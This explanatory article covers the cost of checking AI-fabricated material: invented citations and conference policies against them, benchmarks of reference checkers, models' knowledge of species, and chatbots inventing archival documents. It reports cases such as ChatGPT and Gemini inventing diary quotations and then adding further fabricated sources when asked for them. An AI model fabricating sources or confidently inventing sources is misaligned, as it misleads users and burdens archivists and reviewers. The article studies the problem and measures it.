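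The usual penalty is now desk rejection, or rejection without a full review. ACL lists invented references as grounds for it, and NeurIPS policy allows the conference to reject a paper or revoke its acceptance. ICLR, another large AI conference, announced in November 2025 that it would desk-reject papers with extensive, undisclosed use of language models. ICLR (2025) also held authors responsible for whatever a model wrote for them.

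ICLR then ran an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions. ICLR (2026) reports that the checker had a significant false-positive rate, flagging, for example, real papers whose foreign-language titles authors had translated into English. Senior reviewers therefore checked the flagged references, and the conference's chairs rechecked them all. At least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference before ICLR rejected any, and authors could appeal.

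### Testing the checkers

How much work a checker creates depends on how often it is wrong. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test to measure this, using 2,526 references in BibTeX, a format many researchers use to store references. Of the references, 1,036 are genuine, mostly to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. The researchers made most of the others by altering genuine references, and took 108 from real incidents. The test covers only whether a reference describes a real paper correctly, not whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for.

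Kim and colleagues sort the errors into 14 types and rank them by the effort a person needs to detect them.

| Effort | Types of error | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A DOI that leads nowhere; a conference that doesn't exist; placeholder authors such as John Doe; a date in the future | One lookup, or none |
| Medium | Real authors with an invented title; a real paper with the wrong authors; a real paper at the wrong conference; a preprint cited as a conference paper; a real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; most of the authors missing | Compare several details with the record |
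| Hard | A title one or two words off; a realistic reference invented from scratch; a preprint with the wrong conference and year | Search several sources and rule out near matches |

Kim and colleagues found no documented case of three of these types: details merged from several papers, most of the authors missing, and a preprint with the wrong conference and year.

Of the 72 real cases classified, 40 were realistic references invented from scratch. These are hard for people to detect but fairly easy for models. GPT-5.1 caught 93% of them, but only 45% of references that listed the wrong authors for a real paper, because catching those requires knowing exactly who wrote the paper.

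The main comparison covers thirteen tools on 1,119 of the references. One only tests whether the DOI works, and the other twelve are language models that judge each reference from memory. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, caught 90.6% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the genuine ones.

### How many flags are correct

More than half the references in that comparison are fabricated, which is nothing like a normal reference list. To see what the rates mean in practice, let D be the share of fabricated references that a tool catches, F its false-positive rate and b the base rate. Out of all references, the tool correctly flags a share D × b and wrongly flags a share F × (1 − b). So

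share of flags that are correct = D × b / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

Kim and colleagues use a base rate of 2%, at which 200 of every 10,000 references are fabricated. Opus 4.7 would flag 181 of those, along with 1,509 of the 9,800 genuine references. Only 10.7% of its 1,690 flags would be correct.

| Tool | Fabricated references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct at a 2% base rate |
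|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| DOI test only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 25.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 catches slightly more fabrications than Opus 4.7, but a person would have to check about 39 of its flags to find one. The base rate affects the percentages in the last column but not the order of the tools, which depends only on D divided by F. The 2% base rate is probably too high for most venues. It is close to Yin's estimate for SSRN, but the estimate for arXiv is 0.39%, and at that rate only about one in 44 of Opus 4.7's flags would be correct.

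A large conference might receive 10,000 papers with 50 references each. Running Opus 4.7 on all 500,000 references would cost about $2,500 at the prices Kim and colleagues list. The model would also wrongly flag about 77,000 genuine references, and people would need about 6,400 hours to clear them at five minutes each.

Dedicated checkers that search databases have the same problem. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalRef flagged about three quarters of both kinds, so its flags barely distinguished faulty references from sound ones, although it expects papers in ACL's format and may do better on those. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers,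 had a similar result on a larger scale. It started with 464 suspicious references, of which manual checking confirmed 30.

The error rates are also unstable. When Kim and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in May 2026, it wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine references. In September, the same test under the same model name gave 15.4% and a higher detection rate. On a smaller sample, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21%. False alarms are especially common for papers published after a model's training data ends. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of genuine references from 2024 and 2025, and Opus 4.7 flagged 95% of a set of genuine biomedical references from 2026. In most of the false alarms on that set, the stated reason was the future date.

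Newer models may do better. In a side test, GPT-5.5 flagged 64% of the fabricated references and none of the 30 genuine ones. With so few genuine references, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 10%.

### Why database lookups raised false alarms

When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 do up to five lookups per reference, it caught 99.0% of the fabrications, but the share of real references it wrongly flagged rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

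Each index is missing different papers. If each of three indexes lacked a third of all genuine papers, independently of the others, 70% of genuine papers would be missing from at least one index but only 4% from all three. Kim and colleagues measured almost exactly this pattern when they applied fixed rules to searches of Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Flagging a reference when any index lacked its title gave a false-positive rate of 72.9%. Flagging it only when all three lacked the title cut the rate to 4.9%. But the stricter rule caught only 25.1% of the fabrications, because it misses those that combine a real title with false details.

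Some searches found nothing because the database rejected the request. A checker that treats a failed search as an empty result will label a genuine paper fabricated whenever a server is down.

Kim and colleagues' own design has two stages. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater searches several databases, so it can still find a paper that one of them lacks, and compares the closest record with the reference detail by detail. It accepts references that match, flags those that the record contradicts, and passes the ones it cannot settle to a language model that can do lookups. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the two stages caught 99.0% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine references. If 2% of references were fabricated, about one flag in three would be correct.

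Nearly all of the improvement came from bibtex-updater. It settled 882 of the 1,119 references, including almost all the genuine ones, which left Sonnet few genuine references to flag by mistake. Of the other 237, Sonnet called 151 fabricated and two genuine, and could not decide on 84, which count as fabricated in the results. Flagging all 237 as fabricated would have changed only two verdicts.

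The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories partly mirror the program's checks, so they leave the program and the two-stage design out of their ranking and describe the results as an upper bound. There is some evidence that the program wasn't merely fitted to the test. It had judged 40 papers to be genuine out of 52 real ones that the researchers discovered they had wrongly labelled as fabricated.

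The choice of genuine references probably matters more. Kim and colleagues included a paper only if they found its title in at least two databases, which excludes the poorly indexed papers most likely to cause false alarms. When they ran bibtex-updater on 152 genuine biomedical references, it left 71% unresolved. With Sonnet judging those, the false-positive rate was 18.9%. At that rate, if 2% of references were invented, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

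### Real papers with wrong details

One of the NeurIPS references that GPTZero lists credits a paper on WebVoyager, a web-browsing program, to "John Doe and Jane Smith". A paper with that title exists, but other people wrote it. Because the paper is real and the fault is in how the reference identifies it, this is neither an existence error nor a content error. Whether it counts as fabricated depends on whose definition is used.

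GPTZero counts it, because a person copying a reference is unlikely to make that mistake. *Testing Our Foundations* also counts a real paper whose listed authors are all wrong. Yin's audit would pass both, because it checks only titles. Conferences disagree too. ICML, another large AI conference, tells its reviewers to call a reference hallucinated only if they can find nothing with a similar title, and excludes swapped authors and wrong venues. ICLR counts real papers with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL gives no definition.

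Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters. In four of their 14 types, they consider the cited paper real and only its description wrong. These four types make up about a quarter of the fabricated references and cover the wrong conference, a preprint presented as published, missing authors, and a preprint with the wrong conference and year. They scored 20 versions of the tools in three ways, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and around 0 for guessing.

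| Tool | All 14 types count as fabricated | The four types left out | Flagging the four types counts as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage design with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |

Under the strictest reading, 16 of the 20 versions change rank and bibtex-updater overtakes the two-stage design. The two-stage design flags 99% of references of the four disputed types, compared with 60% for bibtex-updater. Flagging more of them is an advantage if they are fabrications and a fault otherwise.

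Four types may be too few. Kim and colleagues still count a real paper with swapped authors as a work that does not exist, although ICML excludes this case. They made some of their near-miss titles by removing a hyphen or changing British spelling to American, which people often do. A copy editor would want to know about all of these errors, but a conference that rejects papers over invented references has more reason to use a narrow definition, because a tool that catches all 14 types well will also flag a wrong venue or a missing hyphen as fabrication.

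## Species names and facts about species

A few large indexes cover most scientific references, but facts about species are scattered across many more sources. Checking some of these facts requires examining a preserved specimen in a museum.

Taxonomists, the biologists who classify organisms, name a new species by publishing a description that sets it apart from its relatives and choosing a type specimen, the preserved individual that fixes the name. If specialists later disagree about whether the name covers a particular beetle, they may have to compare it with the type, which may be on another continent. Some types no longer exist. A 1943 air raid on Berlin destroyed much of the city's herbarium, including many plant types.

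Few people can make these comparisons. A group of insects or fungi may have only a handful of living specialists, and checking a machine's claims takes time they could spend describing species. Progress on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) catalogue of extinction risk, gives a sense of the shortage. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) reports that assessing one major group often takes two to five years. By March 2025 the list covered about 169,000 species, roughly 2% of the estimated 8 million on Earth, and was heavily skewed towards vertebrates.

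### Four claims about the cougar

A species name has two parts. In *Puma concolor*, the cougar, *Puma* is the genus, a group of closely related species, and *concolor* identifies the species within it. Related genera form a family, and the ranks above family are order, class, phylum and kingdom. Linnaeus named the cougar *Felis concolor*, and zoologists later moved it to *Puma*, so the older name is now a synonym. The table ranks four claims about the animal by how much work they take to check.

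| Claim | What settles it for the cougar | Why it costs more for an obscure species |
|---|---|---|
| The name *Felis concolor* exists | A lookup in a public register | The register may be incomplete |
| It is no longer the accepted name | The register's list of synonyms | Nobody may have revised the group for decades, or specialists may disagree |
| The species lives from Canada to southern Chile and is not threatened | Its Red List entry | About 49 species in 50 have no entry |
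| A particular animal is a cougar | A clear photograph of an adult | A specialist with a microscope, and sometimes the type specimen |

A checker that consults only a list of accepted names will wrongly reject synonyms such as *Felis concolor*, an older name for the puma (*Puma concolor*). *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on photographs of organisms, counts synonyms as correct for this reason. When specialists disagree about which species belong in a genus, there may be no single correct name to look up.

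Checking facts about how a species lives takes longer than checking its name. *Distilling Named Entity Recognition Models for Endangered Species from Large Language Models* (Atuhurra, Dujohn and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write three sentences on each of 607 endangered species, covering where it lives, what it eats and how it breeds. People then compared the sentences with the Red List, Wikipedia and specialist databases. Checking one species took between five minutes and several hours. Even at five minutes each, the whole set would take about 50 hours. These were relatively easy cases, because every species had its own Wikipedia page.

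A claim can also pass the check because it is vague. One verified sentence places the smoothtooth blacktip shark in warm coastal waters, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. This is true of many fish, but all records of this shark come from the seas around the Arabian Peninsula.

Researchers once spent two years working out the origins of about 48,000 spider names, for example whether a name refers to a place, a person or the animal's shape. Inoshita, Sugeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature*, had GPT-4o-mini do the same work within a day. In a trial on 1,000 names, it agreed with the human labels 93.2% of the time, averaged over six categories. At that rate, about 20,000 of the roughly 290,000 yes-or-no labels in the full set would be wrong. Without the human labels, finding the errors would mean repeating the two years of reading.

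### The Red List test

Uryu's study is the largest test of what language models can recall about species. In August 2025, Uryu asked five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3) about 21,955 species that the IUCN had assessed in 2022 and 2023. The models answered without web search.

| Question | Form of answer | Average score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification from kingdom to family, with unrelated wrong options | Multiple choice | 98.0% | GPT-4.1, 99.5% |
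| The same, with closely related wrong options | Multiple choice | 91.8% | GPT-4.1, 96.9% |
| Conservation status | One of nine categories | 27.2% | GPT-4.1, 42.8% |
| Countries where the species lives | A selection from about 195 | 45.6%, with partial credit | GPT-4.1, 53.4% |
| Threats to the species | A selection from 12 types | 46.4%, with partial credit | Claude Sonnet 4, 47.5% |

Giving every species the most common conservation status would have scored 32.2%. Uryu writes that the models beat this baseline. GPT-4.1 did, but the models' average was 27.2%. Wrong answers were typically about one step from the correct status on the scale, such as "vulnerable" for "endangered".

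Uryu interprets the contrast between the classification and status results as a gap between knowledge and reasoning, and suspects that it comes from how these models are built. The test is weak evidence for that. The models received only a species name and no population figures to reason from, so they would naturally answer by recalling the published category. The IUCN revises categories, so some models may have recalled an old one. The classification questions also had an easier format, because the right answer was always among the options. A model that can open the species' Red List page should do much better on status.

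The figures on threats deserve caution. Uryu reports that 90.3% of answers named at least one correct threat and that the models named an average of 1.7 false threats per species. If both figures are right, at least 30% of the threats named were correct, but the study reports 4.2%.

The models scored lower on neglected groups, and the gap varied by question. On classification, they scored 95.6% for vertebrates, 95.1% for plants, 89.1% for invertebrates and 87.5% for fungi. On countries, they scored 53.5% for vertebrates and 16.7% for fungi. On status, they scored 50.8% for mammals, 33.5% for amphibians and 19.3% for plants. They scored higher for amphibians than for mammals on countries, perhaps because many amphibians live in small, well-mapped areas.

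The gap is probably wider for obscure species. Only 224 of the species were fungi and 1,353 were invertebrates, and specialists had already assessed them all. When Atuhurra's team told GPT-4 to say if it had no information, it gave answers for 97% of the birds but only 49% of the arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders.

### Newer models and rare plants

Evidence on 2026 models is less complete. For ecology, *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey published in June 2026, still relies on Uryu's results and on an earlier test of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o by Dorm, Millard and colleagues.

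The most informative newer test is on plants. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Long-Tail Plant Taxonomic Knowledge with PTTB-600* (2026) tested 31 models or model settings on 600 questions in Chinese in May 2026, again without search. Every model got at least 197 of the 200 general questions right. The six best models got 291 to 297 of the 300 more specialised questions right. On the last 100, which mostly required naming a rare genus without multiple-choice options, those six scored between 63 and 90. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 90 and GPT-5.5 scored 69. Letting a model reason at length before answering added 20 to 65 correct answers out of 600, mostly on the harder questions.

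The form of the question made a large difference to scores. Across the whole test, the models scored between 299 and 310 on the 310 multiple-choice questions, but between 111 and 277 on the 290 that required them to supply the answer. Multiple-choice scores like Uryu's 94.9% for classification are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can name a plant without a list of options. The two tests differ too much to measure progress between 2025 and 2026, but they suggest that models now answer common-knowledge questions almost perfectly and that the remaining errors are mostly ones few people could spot.

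One question described a plant in the carrot family by the small teeth that stay on its fruit and by the fruit's thin, nearly equal ribs. All 31 models failed to name the genus, *Ostericum*. Their answers included *Oenanthe*, *Chaerophyllum* and *Chamaesium*, all real genera in the right family. A register would confirm that each name exists, just as a case-law database would confirm that a decision exists even if a lawyer has misdescribed it. A checker has to work through a botanical identification key to catch the error.

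Running the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost $2.36, or about 0.4 cents a question. The botanist who drafted the answer key had three colleagues with doctorates in plant taxonomy review it independently.

### Organisms that do not exist

Using invented species avoids most of the work of checking. Any description of a species that does not exist is a fabrication, so nobody has to look up the details.

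*ALCUNA* (Yin, Huang and Wan, 2023), an early benchmark of this kind, measured reasoning with new facts. The researchers created 3,554 artificial organisms by altering the recorded properties of real ones. The "alcuna", for example, combines the alpaca and the vicuña. They gave each model the new organism's properties and then asked questions about it, such as what competes with its natural enemy. Because the models were given these facts, they had no reason to abstain. Most of the models confused an artificial organism with its real relative more often when the two were more alike.

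In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether models abstain when asked about things that don't exist. They made new species names, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, by swapping words between real ones, and removed any that appeared in ITIS, a taxonomic database. They then asked 13 models, mostly from 2024, for information about 2,000 each of invented animals, plants and bacteria. The table shows the share of answers that treated the invented thing as real, and includes a separate test on invented businesses, events and products for comparison.

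| Model | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.9% | 14.0% | 11.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.5% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61.9% | 75.6% | 93.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 82.1% | 91.4% | 18.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.4% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 78.0% |

All 13 models accepted invented bacteria more often than invented animals, and 12 accepted invented plants more often than invented animals. One likely reason models accept invented species names more often than invented business names is that species names follow strict rules, so an invented one looks as plausible as a real one. A Claude model wrote that the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* is native to Mexico, and that it could say little else with confidence. It may have inferred the location from the second word, which honours a botanist who collected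 there. That would be a reasonable guess if the plant were real.

One weakness of the test is that a name missing from ITIS could still be genuine, because ITIS holds about 145,000 records, a small part of all published names. This is unlikely for most random combinations, but ruling it out would require the wider search that Bang and colleagues designed the test to avoid.

Stronger models may now do far better. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues gave 57 models 200 invented names for bacteria, ranging from pairs of English words to a real genus with a made-up second word. The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of answers, and the weakest in about 65%. However, the researchers asked each model to rate how much it knew, which encourages it to admit ignorance, while Bang's team asked for a description,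 as an ordinary user would. Neither test covered real but obscure species, where models tend to abstain less.

### Answering with the genus or family

A naturalist who recognises a plant's genus but not its species writes the genus followed by "sp.". A model that is unsure of the species could likewise give only the genus or family. This partial abstention gives the user more information than "I don't know".

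The evidence for partial abstention, such as naming only the genus when the species is uncertain, is indirect. Rayeed and colleagues asked 18 mid-sized models that anyone can download to name the organism in photographs at each taxonomic rank. Accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum to 12% for the full species name. BioCLIP-2, a model trained specifically on organisms, identified 54% of species. Broader answers are safer, but this is partly a matter of logic, since anyone who names the right species also has the right genus. To abstain partially, a model must also recognise when its species answer is unreliable, which the study doesn't test.

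Scoring matters here as it does for "I don't know", because a test that accepts only the exact species rewards guessing. Rayeed and colleagues also use a score that gives credit for near misses:

score = 2 × (level of the narrowest group containing both answers) / (level of the answer given + level of the correct answer)

If phylum is level 1, genus level 5 and species level 6, the right species scores 1, the genus alone 10/11 (0.91), and a wrong species in the right genus 10/12 (0.83). When the genus is certain and the model has a probability p of picking the right species, naming the species gives a higher expected score only if p + 0.83(1 − p) is greater than 0.91, which means p above about 45%. Training with such a score could therefore encourage partial abstention, although this benchmark fixes the rank in each question, so the model can't choose to give only the genus.

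For some uses, 45% is far too low. The mushroom genus *Amanita* includes edible and deadly species, so someone deciding whether to eat one needs either near certainty about the species or a plain warning. A survey that counts insect families in a stream needs only the family name.

### Evidence of harm

Actual harm is less well documented here than for court filings. In 2023 the New York Mycological Society warned foragers about identification guides on Amazon that appeared to be written by AI, but the warning concerned a risk and did not count poisonings. Münch and colleagues warn that fabricated traits could enter microbiology databases, but describe no case of this happening.

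Atuhurra and colleagues tested GPT-4's statements about endangered species. Before people corrected them, the statements scored about 74% on F1, a measure lowered by both wrong and missing facts, which gives some idea of how reliable an unchecked database would be. The species were all real, so looking up their names would not have exposed any of the errors.

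## Archives and little-documented history

Most documents in an archive exist in a single copy, and few have their own catalogue entry. A reader may have to travel to the archive and read a document, perhaps in a foreign language, to find out whether a chatbot has described it correctly. Family papers are even harder to check, because strangers rarely know they exist.

Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, describes a case of this kind in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026). Sand teaches with one paragraph from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old schoolgirl, whom the essay calls Setsuko S. She had been evacuated to the Japanese countryside, where she went to school and worked in an aeroplane factory. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019. It is not online, and the English translation is Sand's own.

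The paragraph is about Saipan, a Pacific island that American forces captured in the summer of 1944. Setsuko never went there. On 20 August, more than a month after the battle, she read in a newspaper that Japanese civilians had killed themselves in the battle's last days. An American magazine writer had reported the suicides, and Japanese newspapers had exaggerated the story. Setsuko dramatised it further and ended by hoping to be no weaker than the women who had died. Sand uses the paragraph to teach students to ask how people in the past knew what they knew.

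### Three answers about one diary

In spring 2026, a misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a language model had acquired the translation. Sand asked Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and DeepSeek what Setsuko wrote in her diary about Saipan.

DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no widely known or verifiable source for such a diary. ChatGPT invented several lines of quotation. Gemini Pro wrote several paragraphs summarising a diary quite unlike the real one.

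| | The real diary | Gemini Pro's version |
|---|---|---|
| Where Setsuko was | Shizuoka, in mainland Japan | Saipan |
| What she did | Went to school and worked in a factory | Worked as a company typist |
| How she knew about the battle | From a newspaper, weeks later | She watched the American ships arrive |
| Her attitude | Eager to match the women who had died | Pride and duty, giving way to disillusionment |

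When Sand asked for sources, Gemini Pro and ChatGPT added more fabrications. ChatGPT also called the diary one of the most frequently cited, although hardly anyone outside the family and Sand's classes could have read it.

A web search for the diary finds nothing, but the same is true of many genuine diaries. To check further, a suspicious reader would need to learn that the 2019 edition exists, get a copy and read it in Japanese. The opening words were easier to check. Gemini Pro gave them as "Now begins our cave life", and Sand quickly found that phrase online, in popular accounts of the battle that quote an unidentified Japanese soldier. The phrase therefore has another source, but finding out what Setsuko wrote would still require the book.

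The borrowed phrase also suggests where the rest came from. Sand did not mention the battle in the question or say that Setsuko had been on the island. She could have been a postwar tourist, or have lived there in the quieter years of Japanese rule between 1914 and 1944. But most English-language writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, and both chatbots put her in it. Sand calls this a "lowest common denominator problem", in which the most popular sources crowd out less common voices. It also makes the fabrication harder to spot, because a reader who checks the invented diary against histories of the battle will find that it fits, while the real diary, by a girl who knew the battle only from a newspaper, would look less relevant.

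Sand is right to hesitate to draw general conclusions from this test. If the three chatbots were a random sample, two fabrications out of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Answers also vary with the model version, with whether the chatbot searches the web, and by chance between attempts. DeepSeek's good answer doesn't mean that its models are generally careful, as the three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai show. But DeepSeek did abstain in this test, which counts against Sand's suspicion that invention is fundamental to how generative AI works.

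The design would be worth repeating on a larger scale. Many historians hold unpublished documents, and each could mark answers about their own documents in minutes. They would have to keep the documents offline, or later models might be trained on them.

### Tests of historical knowledge

Larger tests cover better-documented history. HiST-LLM (2024) is based on the Seshat Global History Databank, which records facts about past societies in a standard form. *Reasoning4Sciences* gives its size as 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. The models in the original test are now long out of date. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, where guessing would have scored 25%. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic subjects, summed up the results as some expert-level knowledge with significant gaps.

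In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023, 2024 and 2025, including the essays. The models scored near the maximum, but consistently lower on Polish history than on world history. They sometimes put things in the wrong period. They also reasoned from what a historical source said when the task was to analyse the source itself. Someone who made that mistake with Setsuko's diary would use it to learn about the suicides on Saipan, when it is much better evidence of what Japanese schoolgirls were reading in newspapers.

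*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years. Even the best models struggled with the complex questions. Marking the answers took 10,891 criteria, or about 27 per question, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to check a historical argument properly.

Models are also weak on local history. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, found that models did better on the capital region and national matters than on the other regions. History and heritage were among their weakest topics. The regions ranked in much the same order for all three model families, which *CARTE* attributes to how much text about each region the training data contains.

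The answer keys for such tests usually come from published work, which excludes almost everything recorded only in a single box of papers. Models probably do worse on that material than on any of these tests, since their scores fall when the questions move from world history to Polish history and from Paris to the French regions.

### How to conclude that a document does not exist

Suppose a chatbot tells a family historian about a letter from March 1943, in folder 6 of box 14 of a relief committee's papers. The historian emails the archive to ask for a copy. The archivist might proceed as follows:

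1. Check the reference itself. Does the archive hold papers from this committee, and do its reference numbers look like this one? Some fabrications fail at once, because they name a collection or website that has never existed.
2. Search the catalogues. There may be several. McQuirter (2026), in *AI for Archival Research?*, lists four for the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, covering archival inventories, library holdings, digitised material and objects.
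3. Read the finding aid, the archive's inventory of the collection. It may describe box 14 only as "Correspondence, 1940–1950", which neither confirms the letter nor rules it out.
4. Open folder 6, and then the rest of the box in case somebody put the letter back in the wrong place.
5. Consider where else a genuine letter could be. The archive may have renumbered its boxes since somebody cited the letter, or not yet have sorted the papers that contain it. Another institution may hold it.
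6. Ask the historian where the reference came from. If it came from a published book, the author probably saw the letter. If it came from a chatbot, the archivist has a reason to stop, but no proof.

The catalogue often lacks the detail needed for the third step. Hindi (2026) explains in *As AI changes archivists' work, U-M is helping guide the future* that archivists usually describe collections by the box or folder, and that most of the material is not digitised. A researcher may find a box of correspondence covering ten years and not know until they open it whether it holds letters, photographs or telegrams. Archives seldom have the staff to list every item.

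An archivist who spends five seconds on each sheet needs over 80 minutes to search a box of 1,000 sheets, and more than 55 hours to search forty such boxes. A fabrication with an exact folder number is therefore quicker to check than a vague one, such as "a letter in the committee's wartime correspondence".

How much a failed search proves depends on how many genuine documents it would have missed. Let f be the chance, before the search, that the letter is invented, and m the chance that the search would miss it if it were genuine. Then

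chance that the letter is invented, after a failed search = f / (f + (1 − f) × m)

Suppose the chance that a letter is invented (f) is 50%. If only one document in ten has its own catalogue entry, a catalogue search misses 90% of genuine letters (m), and finding nothing raises the chance of invention to just 53%. If opening the box reduces the share missed to 20%, finding nothing there raises the chance to 83%. For a court decision, a nearly complete index that misses 1% of genuine decisions would raise it to 99% after a single failed lookup.

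These values of m are only illustrations. An archivist has no good way to measure m, because nobody knows how many genuine letters a search would miss in an uncatalogued collection. Even after reading every sheet, the archivist can only report that the letter is not in these boxes now.

### The archives that get the requests

In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a heavily used research archive, warned the public in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, gives the examples of the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, neither of which exists. The ICRC advises people to start from its online catalogue or from published scholarship that cites its archives.

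Contrary to the notice, generative AI doesn't always produce an answer and can sometimes indicate that no information exists. DeepSeek did so for Sand, and some models did when Bang's team asked about invented species. But someone who receives a catalogue number can't tell from the answer whether the chatbot should have declined to give one.

The ICRC also had to say that a missing document does not mean it is withholding information. An archivist who has searched properly and found nothing gives the same reply as one who is hiding something, and some archives do keep sensitive records closed. A library can show a reader that a novel is missing from its supposed author's bibliography, but an archivist has no comparable list of every letter a relief committee received.

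Sarah Falls, who heads the Library of Virginia's work with researchers, told Vergano that ChatGPT generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Some of these cite books or unique documents that don't exist, and staff take much longer to rule out the documents. Since only some of the ChatGPT questions contain a fabricated reference, the share that do must be lower than 15%. Paul, in *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI*, applies the figure to all the library's reference questions, which is a small human error. According to Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*, Falls also suggests that people don't seem to believe librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist.

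Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that requests for invented books began after the release of GPT-3.5 in late 2022 (*Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*). They increased in summer 2025, after special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a reading list that a freelancer had made with AI and not checked. Several readers then asked Kristan for the same nonexistent titles by real authors. A librarian can reuse the answer when another reader asks for the same title, but an invented letter may come up only once.

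The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose which ones came from AI. It will probably also limit the time its staff spend on verification. A limit protects the staff, but it makes them less able to help people looking for genuine documents with bad citations, which also take a long time to find. Refusing every reference that came from a chatbot would also turn away people looking for genuine documents. McQuirter, Hagley's reference archivist, reports a sharp increase in AI-assisted requests, and says that some of the researchers might never have noticed the collections otherwise. Chatbots have also sent people to new material that Hagley has not yet processed. Those items exist, but a reader who couldn't find them in the catalogue would probably conclude that the chatbot had made them up.

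In June 2026 thirty archivists, scholars and technologists met for two days at the University of Michigan to discuss how AI is affecting this work. The resulting report, *Archivists in the Loop* (Courtney, Farrell and Johnston, 2026), was published in November and summarises the meeting's themes and recommendations. The Bentley Historical Library's web page for the event, also titled *Archivists in the Loop*, had included the question of what happens when users expect answers like ChatGPT's but find collections described only in broad groups. The page also described plans for a guide to AI tools for reference archivists.

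One participant's account, the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Looping Back*, says many of the discussions were not new. Archivists have argued for decades about whether their search pages should work like Google. *Looping Back* attributes the profession's aversion to describing items one by one partly to a chronic lack of money and technical skill. AI can now automate work that was previously impractical, so the participants discussed what archives should do with it as well as what they can do.

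The most useful thing AI could do about this problem may be to describe more documents individually, which would lower m in the formula above and make a failed search stronger evidence. But a model may invent some of the contents, so somebody would have to open boxes to check a sample. Johnston and Courtney have tried something more modest, asking students to compare keyword search with a tool that answers plain-language questions about finding aids. Such a tool could help people find the right box, but it can't identify contents that the finding aid doesn't describe.

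### Hoaxes before chatbots

Before chatbots existed, people were already inventing history that took far more work to check than to write. From 2012 to 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia editor using the name Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles about Russian history that mixed real people and places with invented events. Zhemao was not fluent in Russian or English. She put Russian sources through translation software, made up details where the result didn't make sense, and then wrote more articles to support those inventions.

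One article described a medieval silver mine at Kashin, including its soil and refining methods. Kashin is a real town, but the mine never existed. In June 2022 the Chinese novelist Yifan, who had come across the mine while researching a book, noticed that the matching Russian articles were much shorter or missing. Russian speakers checked references for Yifan and found that some of the cited pages or editions did not exist. Zhemao had cited a Chinese translation of a real 29-volume history of Russia, but no such translation existed. A source cited for medieval mining methods was a real article about modern automated mining.

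Wikipedia's volunteers normally checked that an article had sources and was not plagiarised, but not whether obscure foreign books supported it. That would have required someone who had the books and could read Russian. Zhemao also gave them reasons not to check by claiming a doctorate from Moscow State University and using at least four other accounts, some of them to vouch for herself. Another editor gave her an award in early 2022. One of her articles, on Soviet deportations of Chinese people, passed Wikipedia's review for its best work, and editors translated it into English, Arabic and Russian.

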